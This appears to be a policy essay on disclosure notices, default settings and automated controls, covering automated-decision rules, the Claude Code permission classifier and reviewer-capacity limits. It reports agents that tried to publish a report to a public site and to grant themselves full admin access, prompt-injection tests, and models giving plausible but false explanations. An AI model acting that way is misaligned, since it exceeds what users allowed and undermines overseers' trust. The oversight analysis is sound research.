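The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure to individuals usually fail. For such a law to work, legislators must choose the right information, companies must present it clearly, and people must read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Any of these steps can go wrong. A single notice may be too long, and even short ones pile up because every bank, shop and app sends its own. Legislators like notices anyway, since they cost the government little and offend few people. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think this is harmful because a legislature that has required a notice may not look for a remedy that works.

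Few people read the small print when they buy software. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who opened it read only a small part.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose the example agency sends a notice with each of its 20,000 wrong decisions. Half of the recipients read it, half of those readers realize that something is wrong, and 40% of those appeal. The agency then receives 2,000 appeals, covering 10% of its wrong decisions. If three-quarters of recipients read a clearer notice, appeals rise to 3,000, and the other 17,000 errors stand.

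But the software shoppers had little reason to open a licence, whereas a rejected applicant has already lost something and may want to know why. The argument is therefore stronger against notices given before a decision than against explanations given afterwards.

Defenders of disclosure also reply that a notice can change a company's behaviour even if hardly any customers read it. Advisers and journalists may read it for them, and the company has to examine its own conduct to write it. In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 drinking-water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. During that period, a federal law began requiring water suppliers to report contaminants and violations to their customers. Among the larger utilities, which had to mail the report to customers, the requirement reduced violations by 30% to 44%, and the more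 severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

The study is good evidence that disclosure can work without many attentive readers, but it doesn't show why it worked. Some customers may have complained, or managers may have fixed problems they would otherwise have had to report. Utilities also take their own water samples, so part of the fall may reflect changes in how they tested. They also had legal limits to report against, whereas a company that only has to announce that it "uses automated tools" reveals nothing that would embarrass its managers into fixing the tools.

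### Notices in Colorado and California

Both states will require information before and after a decision from January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan sets out the main differences:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | A conspicuous notice that the organization uses such software, with instructions for finding out more | A notice, no later than when the business collects the data, of how the system works, which data affect its output, what role people play, and how to opt out or request information |
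| After the decision | An explanation for everyone who receives an unfavourable decision | On request, the system's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output, and how the business used that output |
| Correcting data | Wrong facts, but not scores, predictions or opinions | A general privacy right to correct data, with nothing specific to automated decisions |
| Who must comply | Organizations of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, or that handle data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or that earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data |

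California puts much of its detail in the notice people have the least reason to read, because some people can opt out and need to know about the software before they can refuse it. Colorado's first notice can be a prominent public statement, and most of the detail arrives after a decision has gone against someone. Colorado's timing better fits the evidence on how people read notices. Californians who are rejected also have to know about their right to an explanation and ask for one.

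Colorado's adopted rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A bank may therefore have to explain decisions about existing customers, such as sending a late credit card account to a collector.

The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law required an organization's explanation to give the principal reasons, not simply cite "internal standards or policies". If a reason was a score or an inference, the organization had to say so and identify the data behind it. It also had to disclose any fact that led to automatic refusal and, if information was missing, tell the person what to supply. It could withhold a trade secret only if it told the person that it was withholding something.

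Under the same draft, an organization broke the law if it could not explain how the software had influenced a decision. This provision could matter even if nobody read the notices. An employer that buys a ranking tool would have to find out why it ranks people as it does, and would have good reason not to use the tool if it can't get an answer from the developer.

### A rejected applicant in Colorado

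Suppose an employer rejects an applicant on March 1, 2027, partly because of a low score from its hiring software. The applicant makes each request on the day the previous answer arrives, and the employer takes the full time allowed for each answer.

| What the employer must do | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision | 30 days from the decision | March 31 |
| Answer a request for more information | 15 days from the request | April 15 |
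| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days from the request | April 25 |
| Complete the human review | 45 days from the request | May 30 |

These are the deadlines in the adopted rules, as Staney reports them. The official August draft had the same limits for the explanation and the human review. For requests for more information, it required an immediate answer through a web link or by telephone, and one within ten business days by mail or email. The 30-day limit is also in the statute, according to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026), so the attorney general can't extend it by changing the rules.

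The whole process takes 90 days. An applicant who asks for a review as soon as the explanation arrives can shorten it to 75 days, but has to write the request without the extra information. The August draft required organizations to suspend an unfavourable decision during the review "where possible". An employer that needs someone in April will probably have filled the job by the time the review ends.

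The employer may also refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable. The draft listed seven factors to weigh, including the harm to the person, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the size of the organization. The organization had to prove that a review was unreasonable. For a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable.

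By the end of March, the applicant knows that software influenced the decision and what the employer considers the main reasons. Those reasons may still be too vague to challenge, because the draft accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's summary of comments on a later draft, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill explains why naming a type of data is not enough. If the software recorded four months of relevant experience and the employer required twelve, an applicant who knows both numbers can dispute the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it. They would have to guess what to dispute if they knew only that "employment information" counted against them.

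The applicant can get one of those numbers by asking for their personal data, which under the draft included all the information about them that the software used and the score it produced. If the applicant has sixteen months of experience and the software misread their résumé, they can correct the record, and the employer must repeat the decision with the right figure. But the draft did not generally require the employer to reveal the twelve-month threshold, and the applicant can't correct the score itself.

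The applicant also doesn't learn how the software treated anyone else. If it misread the same résumé layout for 500 people, each would receive a plausible explanation about short experience, with no hint of a software fault. The draft allowed organizations to publish the range of scores or the share of people who received each result, but did not require it.

In one of the draft's examples, a landlord's software sets a tenant's security deposit at $2,500 because the tenant has little rental history. The landlord has charged other tenants as little as $1,500 for an apartment of the same size, and has charged nobody more than $2,500. The draft's sample notice gives the tenant the amount and the reason but not the range, so the tenant has no way of knowing that the deposit is at the top of it.

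Businesses object to the cost. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. As a rough estimate, if the example agency refuses 20% of claims, it sends 200,000 explanations a year, which its software can mostly write. If 5% of recipients ask for more information and each answer takes 15 minutes, staff spend 2,500 hours a year on them, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Human reviews would cost extra, but answering questions costs far less than checking every decision in advance.

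### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must generally tell the user why and whether it used software to decide. All but small platforms must also send the reasons for each decision, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

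In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. That is about 3.5 million a day, or 41 every second, far more than any one person could read.

Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs examined 156 million entries from two months for *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2024). Platforms had detected and decided most of the cases automatically. But X reported that it relied only on people, even though its transparency report described automatic detection. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. TikTok may remove far more, X may report far less, or the two may count decisions differently.

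Trujillo and colleagues compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent, and that X's was the worst. In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues blamed part of the problem on the database's design, which left platforms a lot of discretion over what to report. If one platform classifies a removal as hate speech and another files the same kind of removal as a general breach of its terms, their counts of hate speech removals aren't comparable. Both studies cover the database's first months, and the Commission has since revised the reporting form.

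Even with better categories, the database couldn't be used to check accuracy, because it leaves out the posts themselves. A researcher can count how many posts a platform removed automatically for hate speech, but can't read one and judge whether the platform was right to remove it. The Act has a separate procedure for that kind of work. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request unpublished data from the largest platforms to study the risks those platforms create.

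The database is still useful to audiences that can work with it. Researchers found the contradictions in X's reporting within months, without asking X for anything. A regulator can use such contradictions to decide which platform to inspect first.

### Registers of government algorithms

A public register lists the systems an organization uses, not its individual decisions. New York City's Local Law 35 requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. In 2026 the State Comptroller followed up on a 2023 audit of the city's AI governance. The city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, carried out some risk assessments only voluntarily, and had no formal process for the public to raise concerns.

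The city's technology office replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but a longer list doesn't show how many tools it leaves out. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to assess the tools and handle complaints. The law required the city to create it by June, and by late summer the city had budgeted for six positions but announced little else.

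Federal agencies have had similar trouble. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories of AI uses had given incomplete or inaccurate information.

An auditor can estimate how complete a register is by making a second list from another source. Suppose a city's register contains 40 tools. The auditor searches the city's purchasing records and finds 30 tools, of which 20 are on the register. This suggests that the register covers about two-thirds of the city's tools, and that the city probably uses about 60 (40 × 30 / 20). The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a tool more likely to be on the other. Free tools and software written by staff may be missing from both lists, in which case the true number is higher.

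Even a complete register would not have exposed Australia's unlawful cancellations, because the agency would have listed them as lawful. A register mainly helps people who can investigate further. A lawyer can use it to find out which system to ask about, and an auditor can use it to draw a random sample of systems to examine.

### Agents that identify themselves

When an AI agent acts for a user, the business on the other side may also need information. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time, and logging their activity. With an identifier, a website's operator could tell that a visitor is an agent and find out who is responsible for it.

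A simple label is easy to fake. Tobin South and colleagues suggest a stronger version in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It builds on the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. When a user authorizes an agent, the agent receives a digitally signed credential showing whom it acts for and what it may do. The website checks the signature before accepting an order. A user could then let an agent buy groceries without letting it open a line of credit.

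Existing transparency laws mostly have a different purpose. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act generally requires developers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This protects someone chatting with a customer service bot but does little for an online shop when an AI agent fills in the order form.

Businesses disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of the AI browser Comet, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user, and that Amazon wanted to keep showing people advertisements.

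A shop will struggle to stop fraud or trace the source of a thousand mistaken orders if it can't recognize agents. But recognizing them also lets the shop exclude them or charge them more. It could adapt its product descriptions to the agent's model, since a single sentence can raise the price an agent will accept. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring agents to prove that they have a user's authority while letting them conceal their model and the user's maximum price. The shop could then hold someone responsible for an order without learning details that would help it exploit the agent.

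Logs are mainly for the user and anyone who later investigates a mistake. A useful log of a purchase would contain the user's instructions, the products the agent considered, their prices, what it bought, and any approval the user gave. If an agent spends $400 after its user set a limit of $100, an investigator can use the log to check whether the agent ignored the limit or the user approved an exception. The agent's explanation of why it chose a product is weaker evidence, because a language model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

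If logs were in a standard format, customers could also use them to find out whether their agents overpay. A consumer organization could collect the 1,180 purchases in the earlier estimate from 118 volunteers who each share ten, if the volunteers are split evenly between the agents and buy similar things. But shopping records can reveal an illness or a pregnancy, so customers should decide whether to share them, and a law should limit how long companies keep them.

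### Choosing a disclosure rule

Legislators have to decide whether to require individual explanations, aggregate figures or both. A system that decides about benefits or jobs needs both, because people need an explanation of their own case to appeal it, and only aggregate figures can show the error rate. For the example agency, the aggregate report could contain the number of decisions, refusals, appeals and reversals for each type of claim, along with the error rate from its sample audit.

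An agency could print a short code on every explanation of a decision, identifying the rule that determined the result. When ten clients bring a welfare adviser letters with the same code, the adviser has reason to suspect a problem with the rule. The agency could also sort appeals by code to see which rules people challenge most often.

A standard format matters most for researchers and regulators, who need to compare organizations. The law should specify the fields, define each category with examples, and require dates and software version numbers. A person who has just lost a benefit needs a short letter in plain language. The agency can produce both the standard report and the letter from the same record. A single document for both audiences would probably be too long for the claimant and too vague for the researcher.

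Somebody also has to check that the information is true. A recipient usually can't tell whether the stated reason was the real one, but a regulator with access to the software can test it. If a letter gives four months of experience as the reason for a refusal, the regulator can change the figure to twelve and run the application again. If the software still rejects it, the letter left out something important. If the regulator tests 300 random refusals in this way and finds no misleading explanations, then by the rule of three the share of misleading explanations is probably below about 1%. The regulator should draw those cases from the log of decisions rather than from a file of letters, which would leave out everyone who should have received an explanation and didn't.

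## Choosing default settings

A default setting determines what happens to people who don't read a notice or don't act on it, so it suits decisions that are too numerous to consider one by one. A programmer who answers 100 permission prompts a day from a coding agent answers about 25,000 in a working year. The company that makes the agent can replace most of those decisions, for all its customers, by deciding once what the agent may do without asking. It can spend far more time and use far more evidence than a user can for one prompt, but any mistake affects everyone who keeps the default.

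### Why people keep a default

People keep defaults for three main reasons. Changing a setting takes effort, even if it takes only a few clicks. Many people also take the default as advice from someone who knows more than they do. And once they think of the default as what they already have, giving it up feels like a loss.

*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013), a study of defaults that lawmakers create to protect people, cites a survey of employees who had kept the default in their retirement plan. About 38% said they had never got around to choosing, 28% said they lacked information, 20% said they thought their employer had endorsed the default, and 19% said they had not known they could change it.

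The best-known evidence that defaults work also comes from retirement saving. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large US health care and insurance company whose employees originally had to sign up for its retirement plan. From April 1998, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund unless they chose otherwise. Between 3 and 15 months after joining the company, 86% of them were in the plan, compared with 37% of the previous year's recruits at the same stage. The participation gap between white and black employees shrank from 21 percentage points to 7.

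The default also led some people to save less than they otherwise would have. Of the automatically enrolled participants, 76% contributed exactly 3% of pay, a rate that only about 10% of other participants had chosen. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. If employees outside the plan are counted as saving nothing, the average for all new employees rose by only about 40%, from about 2.7% of pay (0.37 × 7.4) to 3.8% (0.86 × 4.4), even though participation more than doubled.

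Even that gain may not last. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. Extrapolating from employees' first year, as early research did, suggested that these policies raised saving by 2.6% of income, but the long-run estimate was 0.6%. Employees who had to sign up themselves gradually caught up, and people who changed jobs often withdrew their savings. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase.

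Defaults influence many other choices too. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In the studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by 27 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely. Ten of the 58 results showed no clear effect, and in two, people chose the option less often when it was the default.

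Defaults had more influence when they seemed to convey a recommendation or to represent the status quo. The studies showed no such pattern for the effort of switching, but few of them had made switching noticeably harder, so this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter.

### How banks talked customers out of a default

Before 2010, most US banks covered card payments that overdrew a customer's account and charged a fee. According to Willis, the typical debit card overdraft was about $20 and the typical fee $27. The 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of all overdraft fees. Regulators, citing the research on retirement saving, changed the default so that banks could charge for covering cash withdrawals and one-off card payments only if the customer had signed up.

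The banks set out to get customers to sign up for overdraft cover. They telephoned customers who often overdrew, posted staff beside cash machines, and mailed out stamped cards with a box to tick. Some customers could not use online banking until they had clicked to accept or refuse the cover, so they could no longer keep the default by doing nothing. Banks also presented the date when the rule took effect as a deadline for signing up, and several told customers that most people preferred to have the cover.

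By the end of 2010, customers at a group of large banks had signed up 15% of accounts for overdraft coverage. Among accounts overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of that year, the share was 45%, and at the banks with the highest rates it was 66%. But in a 2012 survey, more than three-quarters of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a payment declined than pay a $35 fee.

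The rule clearly did least for the people it was mainly supposed to help, but Willis seems a little harsh in calling the default a dramatic failure. More than half of the heavy users at those large banks had not signed up by the end of the year. Some customers may also have wanted the cover for emergencies, and Willis accepts that the sign-up rates don't show who was better off with it.

Willis concludes that a protective default is likely to fail when a company has a strong reason to oppose it, the company can reach the people the default protects, the choice is confusing, and those people have no firm preference. Employers and pension providers generally benefit when employees save, so nobody was trying to talk the employees in Madrian and Shea's study out of the savings plan.

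The law can also weaken a company's reason to oppose a default. Credit card issuers need similar consent before they charge customers for exceeding their credit limit, but other rules cap those fees. Most issuers decided that the capped fees were not worth a campaign for consent.

### How Claude Code's default changed

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default before it ran a command. Many users abandoned this setting, although they weren't being urged to switch the way bank customters can be. Keeping it meant answering every prompt, whereas an employee can keep a retirement plan's default by doing nothing.

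Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Such a rule can be harmless if it covers only a tool that formats code. But 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

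Anthropic chose the new default itself. It had first offered the automated check as a research preview that developers had to turn on, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It justified the change with its study of 1,053 testers, its grading of real sessions, and attacks by outside firms. One of these firms, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. With the check on, none of its attacks succeeded against the three Claude models tested. But without the check, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so this result is weak evidence of how much protection the check adds.

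Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without stopping, and advertises that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat its safety tests, though it doesn't make the evidence wrong. The published results mainly compare the check with approving single commands, and don't include a comparison with reviewing all of an agent's changes together at the end, as YoloFS allows. Reviewing at the end might be a better default for some work.

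Anthropic set out to show that the check was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That standard is sensible for a default, which mostly affects people who never change it, but wrong for an unusually careful user. In March 2026, the company's engineers wrote that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

A new default doesn't automatically reach people who had already left the old one. If a quarter of sessions bypass all checks, dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, and users stop 13.6% of those they review, as the testers did, then users would stop about 10 of every 100 dangerous commands. If the automated check, which stopped 89%, replaced users' review in the other sessions, it would stop about 67. To stop 89, it would also have to cover the sessions that bypass all checks. Anthropic said that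 people who had chosen a different setting might get a one-time invitation to switch, but it has not published how many accepted.

Users can change modes with a keyboard shortcut, and an administrator can set a starting mode for a whole organization or turn off the automated check. According to Anthropic's documentation, a starting mode set for a project or an organization overrides the one the user chose. Organizations that use Anthropic's special configuration for US health-privacy law start with manual approval instead. The people whose records an agent handles have no say in these settings.

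### Defaults that the law sets

Article 25 of the GDPR requires organizations to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. It also bars them from making someone's data available to an unlimited number of people unless that person takes some action. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly because it had made children's accounts public by default.

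European law also generally requires websites to get consent before they track visitors with cookies, so the default is no tracking. This default meets all of Willis's conditions for failure. Many websites earn money from tracking, they can ask every visitor for consent, and few visitors understand the options or have thought about them. Websites therefore show cookie banners, and many people accept tracking just to get rid of the banner.

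Elsewhere, people who want to avoid tracking have often had to opt out, which is easy to get wrong. Willis cites a test in which well-educated internet users who cared about privacy tried various opt-out tools. None blocked as much tracking as they wanted, though most believed they had. Some had turned on a browser feature called Tracking Protection without realizing that they also had to give it a list of websites to block.

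A browser signal can replace thousands of these choices with one. An early version, Do Not Track, failed because websites could ignore it. California requires businesses to treat its successor, Global Privacy Control, as a valid request not to sell or share the user's data. From January 2027, the state will also require browsers to offer such a signal, but users will still have to turn it on.

The signal does not cover California's new right to opt out of some automated decisions. Californians will have to opt out with each business separately, and generally can do so only where the business doesn't offer an appeal instead. Automation is therefore the default in California, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR makes human involvement the default.

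If few people change a default, these two laws could lead to very different numbers of automated decisions about similar people. California's default may still be reasonable, because people who never consider the matter may be better off with software if it makes fewer mistakes than staff do and they can appeal. But a business that saves money by automating has no reason to make opting out easy, so California should not take a low opt-out rate as evidence that people are content.

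### A procedure for choosing

The first step is to estimate how much harm each option would do to people who never touch the setting. Suppose the example agency asks 10,000 claimants a year to confirm that their details are still correct, and 3,000 never reply. It has to decide whether silence stops the payment or lets it continue. Let p be the share of silent claimants who are no longer eligible. Let w be the harm of withholding a dollar from an eligible person, divided by the harm of paying a dollar to an ineligible one. If the payments are of similar size, stopping them does less harm only when:

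p > w / (1 + w)

If the agency considers withholding a dollar from an eligible person three times as harmful as paying one to an ineligible person, it should stop payments by default only if more than 75% of the silent claimants are ineligible. Its staff can estimate that share by tracing a random sample of 300. If 180 are ineligible, the estimated share is 60%, give or take about six points, and payments should continue while the agency investigates. Stopping them would cut off about 1,200 eligible people.

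HMRC faced a similar choice when it suspended Child Benefit before hearing from parents. It confirmed 38% of those cases as ineligible, so suspending first made sense only if withholding a pound from an eligible family did less than about 60% of the harm of paying a pound to an ineligible one.

The designer should also ask who gains when people change the default. Suppose a shopping agent may spend up to $100 without asking its user. Shops would like a higher limit, and so would the agent's maker if it earns a commission on each sale. Either could ask the user to raise the limit at checkout, when the user is in a hurry. A regulator could forbid such requests during a purchase, or it could ban the commission to weaken the maker's reason to ask, much as the cap on credit card fees removed most of the issuers' reason to seek consent.

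How hard it is to change a setting should depend on how much harm a hasty choice could do. A user should be able to return to a safer setting with one click. Turning off a protection can take longer, and the change can expire at the end of the session so a decision made for one urgent job doesn't last for years. Governments sometimes require much more effort. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarized statement, as Jachimowicz and colleagues note. Too much effort traps people in a default that doesn't suit them, and can lead them to bypass the whole system, as many Claude Code users did.

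Finally, the designer should measure the result by group. The 45% sign-up rate among heavy users mattered more than the large banks' overall average, which could have made the rule look successful because 85% of accounts were still protected from overdraft fees. The most reliable test is to give random groups of new users different defaults and compare the results, including for those with the most to lose. The test should also run long enough to measure lasting effects, since the early gains in retirement saving were larger than the lasting ones.

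### Steering people without their agreement

Defaults can work because people don't notice them, which is also the main moral objection to them. Willis describes how the New York Times raised its home-delivery price by 5% during a recession and kept 99.99% of its subscribers. An editor credited automatic credit card renewals and said of the subscribers, "they're literally not understanding what they're paying". A company that relies on such inattention can hardly claim that its customers agreed.

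Most settings need a default because something has to happen when a user chooses nothing, but that doesn't entitle the designer to pick the most profitable one. Designers can sometimes avoid a default by requiring everyone to choose. This is reasonable for one important decision, such as whether to become an organ donor, but it can't work for 25,000 permission prompts a year. A company can also use a compulsory choice to push people toward the option it prefers, as the banks did.

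A company can test whether people would agree to a default if they understood it. It could explain the options to 400 randomly chosen users and require each of them to choose. If 360 pick the default, about 87% to 93% of all users would probably do the same, and the company can defend applying it to people who never think about the matter. If only 200 pick it, the company should reconsider. It should also tell everyone what the default is and why it was chosen. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosing the designer's intent among the features that affect a default's legitimacy, and raises the question of whether such changes make the default less effective. If people stop accepting a default once they know its purpose, they probably didn't want it.

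Users can agree only to their own risks. A programmer may accept that an agent will sometimes delete the wrong file, but can't accept on behalf of a company's customers that the agent will sometimes publish their records. A default that users can switch off is therefore not enough to protect other people from harm, however many users approve of it.

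## Automatic checks, escalation to people and hard limits

When an AI agent handles a customer's records, protecting that customer requires a control that covers every action the agent attempts. No organization can have people review all of those actions.

An automatic check is a second piece of software that examines each decision and either passes or blocks it. Escalation sends the most doubtful cases to a person and lets the rest go ahead. A hard limit stops anything that exceeds a set amount or speed, or that is of a forbidden kind. For example, it might stop a payment over $5,000, more than 150 benefit cancellations in a day, or any deletion of records. Hard limits are cruder than automatic checks but easier to predict, because they usually only compare a number with a threshold instead of assessing the case.

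### Why escalating more can catch less

A review team can find far more errors if it chooses its cases well. Suppose the example agency gives each decision a risk score, and the 64,000 riskiest decisions contain 8,000 of the year's 20,000 errors. If its ten reviewers catch half of the errors they see, they would find 4,000 by checking those decisions, compared with 640 by checking 64,000 chosen at random.

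A manager might then escalate 256,000 cases, because those contain 14,000 errors. But the same ten reviewers would have less than four minutes per case. If their detection rate fell to 20%, they would find 2,800 errors. Escalating more cases finds more errors only if the detection rate stays above about 29%.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this problem for coding agents. Turan labelled 125 possible agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult to judge, and counted 83 as dangerous because they needed a person's approval or should never run. Software scored the risk of each action from 0 to 100. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the others went ahead. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is:

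r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If the reviewer's capacity, C, is 50, the reviewer catches everything in the first 50 reviews, 80% at the 60th, and 20% from the 90th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
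| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 50, escalating everything lets through about 32 of the 83 dangerous actions, while the best setting lets through about 18. If the system escalates too few actions, the software allows dangerous ones. If it escalates too many, the reviewer uses the most reliable reviews on routine actions and has little attention left for dangerous ones that come later.

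This is a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. That assumption largely produces the result, since a reviewer who never tired would do best by seeing everything. The percentages also depend on one person's labels. When Turan had an AI model label the same actions in three different roles, it labeled 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. The simulation also overstates how well fresh reviewers perform, because it assumes they make no mistakes, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

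Even the best settings in the simulation escalated about two-thirds of the actions, so it doesn't support a token amount of review either. That share is high because two-thirds of the actions were dangerous and the scoring software handled them poorly. In ordinary work, where most commands are harmless, the best share to escalate would probably be much lower.

An organization can act on the general point without knowing the exact curve. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer at each level of risk, and tracking how long cases wait and how long reviewers spend on them. When the workload exceeds the maximum, the organization should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The example agency's team can handle about 1,230 cases a week. If the software escalates 1,500, the other 270 should wait so that reviewers don't have to rush,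 and payments should continue in the meantime. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent altogether or reverse what it has done, since refusing one command may not be enough.

### An automatic check on a coding agent

The check in Claude Code is a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. According to Anthropic, it looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Its decisions also depend on the circumstances. Uploading code to a team's private storage is routine, but uploading the same code to a public site could leak it, so the software first checks where the code is going. The classifier also checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them.

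When a check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for the next step. In another case, a user wanted read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

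If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. This is a sensible trigger for escalation, because repeated blocks suggest that the agent is taking the wrong approach or that the check is wrong about the task, and the user is well placed to tell which. But the user then sees the same kind of prompt that people approve 97% of the time.

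Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and organizations can add their own prohibitions. These limits apply only to the agent, so the user can still run such a command personally. Unlike a cap on payments, they depend on an AI model recognizing that an action belongs to a forbidden category, so the classifier can still approve a forbidden action by mistake.

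Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones contained serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. Besides lacking random assignment, this comparison leaves out every session the systems did not flag. Suppose the systems had flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all automatically checked ones. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all checked ones, and the check would look slightly worse than manual approval. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the real flagging rates. The gap is encouraging, but it does not show that the check prevented more than half of the harm.

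### Legal limits on automated trading

Financial trading has had detailed rules for automatic controls for more than a decade. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its market access rule. Some customers had been using a broker's connection to send exchanges orders that bypassed the broker's controls, a practice known as "naked" access. The rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers to systematically limit how much money such orders could cost them.

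The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms, explains the broker's main duties. The broker's system must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear to be mistakes. The broker generally has to control these limits itself, so customers cannot set the limits on their own trades. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

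EU rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have, among other things:

- limits on the price, value and size of each order, and on the number of messages sent to the market;
- a counter that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on;
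- a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all orders not yet carried out;
- real-time monitoring by the trader and by an independent risk team, with alerts within five seconds;
- a yearly self-assessment, including tests at twice the highest volume of the past six months.

A firm can submit an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk department has to verify the request and a designated person has to authorize it. A benefits agency could copy this rule by requiring a caseworker who wants to exceed a limit to get approval from someone who does not gain from clearing the queue.

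A kill switch is useful only if the firm knows what it is stopping. The EU rule therefore requires firms to be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, trading desk or client. AI agents need similar tracing, because one agent can start others. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down the main agent should also shut down every agent it has launched, with a time limit on each as a backup. Stopping a system can cause harm, so the EU rule requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Similarly, a benefits agency that switches off its software needs another way to make that day's payments.

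### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets, describes what happened next.

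The trader checked the basket's value in one field on the screen. That field depended on a price from an outside data feed, which was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some reported hard blocks, which the trader could not override. Most reported soft blocks, which the trader could override, and the trader dismissed these all at once without reading them. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

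| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks on single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

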